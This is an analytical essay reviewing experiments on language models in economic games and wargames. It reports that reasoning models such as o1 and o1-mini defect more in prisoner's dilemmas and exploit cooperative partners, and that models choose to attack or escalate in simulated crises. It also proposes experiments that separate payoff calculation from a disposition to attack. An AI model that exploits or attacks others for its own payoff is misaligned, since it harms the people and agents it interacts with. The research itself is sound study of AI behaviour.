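If models attack because they calculate that attacking benefits them, better reasoning might make them more dangerous. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, looked for this effect in games about money. In one game, four players could each keep 100 points or put them into a pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so keeping them is the dominant strategy. But if everyone contributes, all four double their points.

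OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado had it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in 33. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

They then compared ordinary models with "reasoning models", which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single-round prisoner's dilemma.

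| Ordinary model and its reasoning counterpart | Ordinary | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 (OpenAI) | 95 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 | 96 |

Reasoning can make a cooperative model defect, but it doesn't always. Two of the four model families account for almost all of the drop in cooperation. Of the other two, DeepSeek's non-reasoning model already hardly cooperated, and Claude cooperated nearly every time even with reasoning. The Claude comparison is also one of the best controlled, because it switches reasoning on and off in a single model, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways.

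Defecting in a single anonymous game is also the textbook strategy for a player who wants only points. Li and Shirado never told the models to want only points, but in one chain of reasoning they describe, GPT-4o supplied that aim itself, and its last step was to "ensure self-interest". Tewolde and colleagues did give their models that aim, so the near-universal defection they found in single games shows that the models can follow the instruction, but it is little evidence of what they would do without it.

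Repeated games are a better test of whether reasoning helps, because even a selfish player can benefit from cooperating in them. Li and Shirado had groups of four play the pool game for ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned more than five times as much as all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 did better than its partners by exploiting them, but GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less. In evenly mixed groups, o1 became more cooperative, but the overall contribution rate still settled below 50 per cent.

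Li and Shirado deliberately withheld the fact that the game would continue, to avoid prompting the models to recite what they had read about repeated games. The models could learn of each new round only when it arrived, so they could not plan for later rounds, however well they reasoned. The result therefore may not show clever players defeating themselves.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with enforcement. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to give to that group's common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent before the members shared it equally. In one group, members could pay to reward or punish each other.

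Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people gave in the experiment this one was based on, and none of the four ordinary models ever gave five tokens or fewer. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and gave five or fewer 69 per cent of the time. It wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff where nobody could punish it.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning undermines cooperation, but one of their own comparisons shows the opposite trend. They ran another reasoning model, o3-mini, at three levels of effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run in which the copies swung between giving a lot and giving little, so it proves nothing alone. Still, the comparison makes it hard to defend a simple rule that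 more reasoning means less cooperation.

Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from research on games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. A simpler explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the standard solution to the problem as it interprets it. In a one-shot dilemma, that solution is to defect. When other players can punish or respond, the solution may be to cooperate, and the evidence from those games is much less consistent.

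### Recitation, roles and reasons

A model can also reach the standard solution by reproducing it from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The models in Chupilkin's ten-round game may also have reproduced a memorized answer. The game closely resembles the textbook example of backward induction, and the models gave the textbook answer even though the rules allowed another.

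Another problem is that the models were playing roles. Payne told them that one of his two leaders was unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When a model in that role wrote that its unpredictable reputation would keep the enemy guessing, it was playing the part. Payne answers that each model took both roles and that the differences between models persisted. That is a good reason to think the models differ, but it cannot show how violent any of them would have been without an assigned role. The models also had nothing at stake, while people in laboratory games at least risk a little money.

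If models had a stable disposition to attack, different experiments should rank them in roughly the same order. Payne sees such consistency between his crises and an earlier tournament he ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros. Over almost 32,000 decisions in that tournament's repeated prisoner's dilemmas, Google's models were ruthless, OpenAI's were cooperative even when others exploited them, and Claude was flexible. Chupilkin's results do not fit that pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5 was the most warlike model in Chupilkin's results and Anthropic's Sonnet by far the most peaceful, while in Payne's open-ended crises Claude escalated relentlessly and GPT-5.2 held back. The experiments used different versions of the models, which may explain some of the reversal, and differences between the games presumably explain the rest. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so even a stable ranking might no longer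 apply.

The models' own explanations are weak evidence of what caused their choices. Chupilkin describes them as arguments that the models produced just before acting, and warns against treating them as a window into the mind. But his prompt asked for the action first, then the message, then the reasoning, so the models may have chosen before they explained. Payne's design is better in this respect because each model had to write its assessment and forecast before choosing. Still, GPT-5.2 often described accurately how its restraint was inviting attack and then showed restraint again.

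Experiments that change a model's reasoning are more informative than those that only record it. Li and Shirado changed GPT-4o's choices by making it reason for longer, and Elbaum and Panter changed Mistral's by telling it what to think about. Written reasoning therefore seems to affect what some models do, but neither experiment shows that the reason a model gives is what caused its choice. A researcher could test that by replacing the model's argument with the opposite one before the model chooses. If it still chooses the same action, the argument probably didn't affect its choice.

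### How to tell a disposition from a solution

League and Dawson propose an experiment that would separate some of these explanations. It would use one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and vary only whether players choose from a list of moves or write their own, and whether they set their own goals or are assigned them. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. If the violence appeared only with assigned goals or a list of moves, the earlier results would reflect the studies' rules more than the models.

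That design would not show whether a model attacks because attacking raises its payoff. To find out, researchers would have to change the payoffs while keeping the wording almost the same. Suppose a player knows that the game will last ten rounds and that its opponent will never attack, so fear cannot be a motive. Three kinds of player would behave differently in this game.

| Payoffs | Wants only points | Disposed to attack | Unwilling to exploit |
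|---|---|---|---|
| Peace pays more than a successful attack | Waits | Attacks at once | Waits |
| An attack pays 4 once, and then all payments stop | Waits, then attacks in round ten | Attacks at once | Waits |
| An attack pays 4 in that round and every later one | Attacks at once | Attacks at once | Waits |

In the table, peace earns 3 points a round in the second and third versions. Chupilkin's prompt was compatible with the second version but also with rules under which attacking at once is correct, so his results cannot distinguish a player that plays for points from one disposed to attack. The first version would probably expose a model that recited the answer to the prisoner's dilemma, because such a model would attack even though peace earned more.

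Researchers could then bring fear back by telling the model how likely the opponent is to attack. In the stag hunt with the original payoffs, a player who wants only points should switch from waiting to attacking when that risk reaches 50 per cent. If being caught unprepared means ruin, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent. A model that changed its threshold with the payoffs would be calculating, while one that attacked at the slightest risk under both sets of payoffs would be showing something closer to a disposition. Researchers could test how much that disposition depended on the word "attack" by renaming the move "option B".

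A model could pass all these tests through problem-solving alone and still be dangerous. If asked to maximise its points in the third version, it would attack at once, even though it knew its opponent was harmless.
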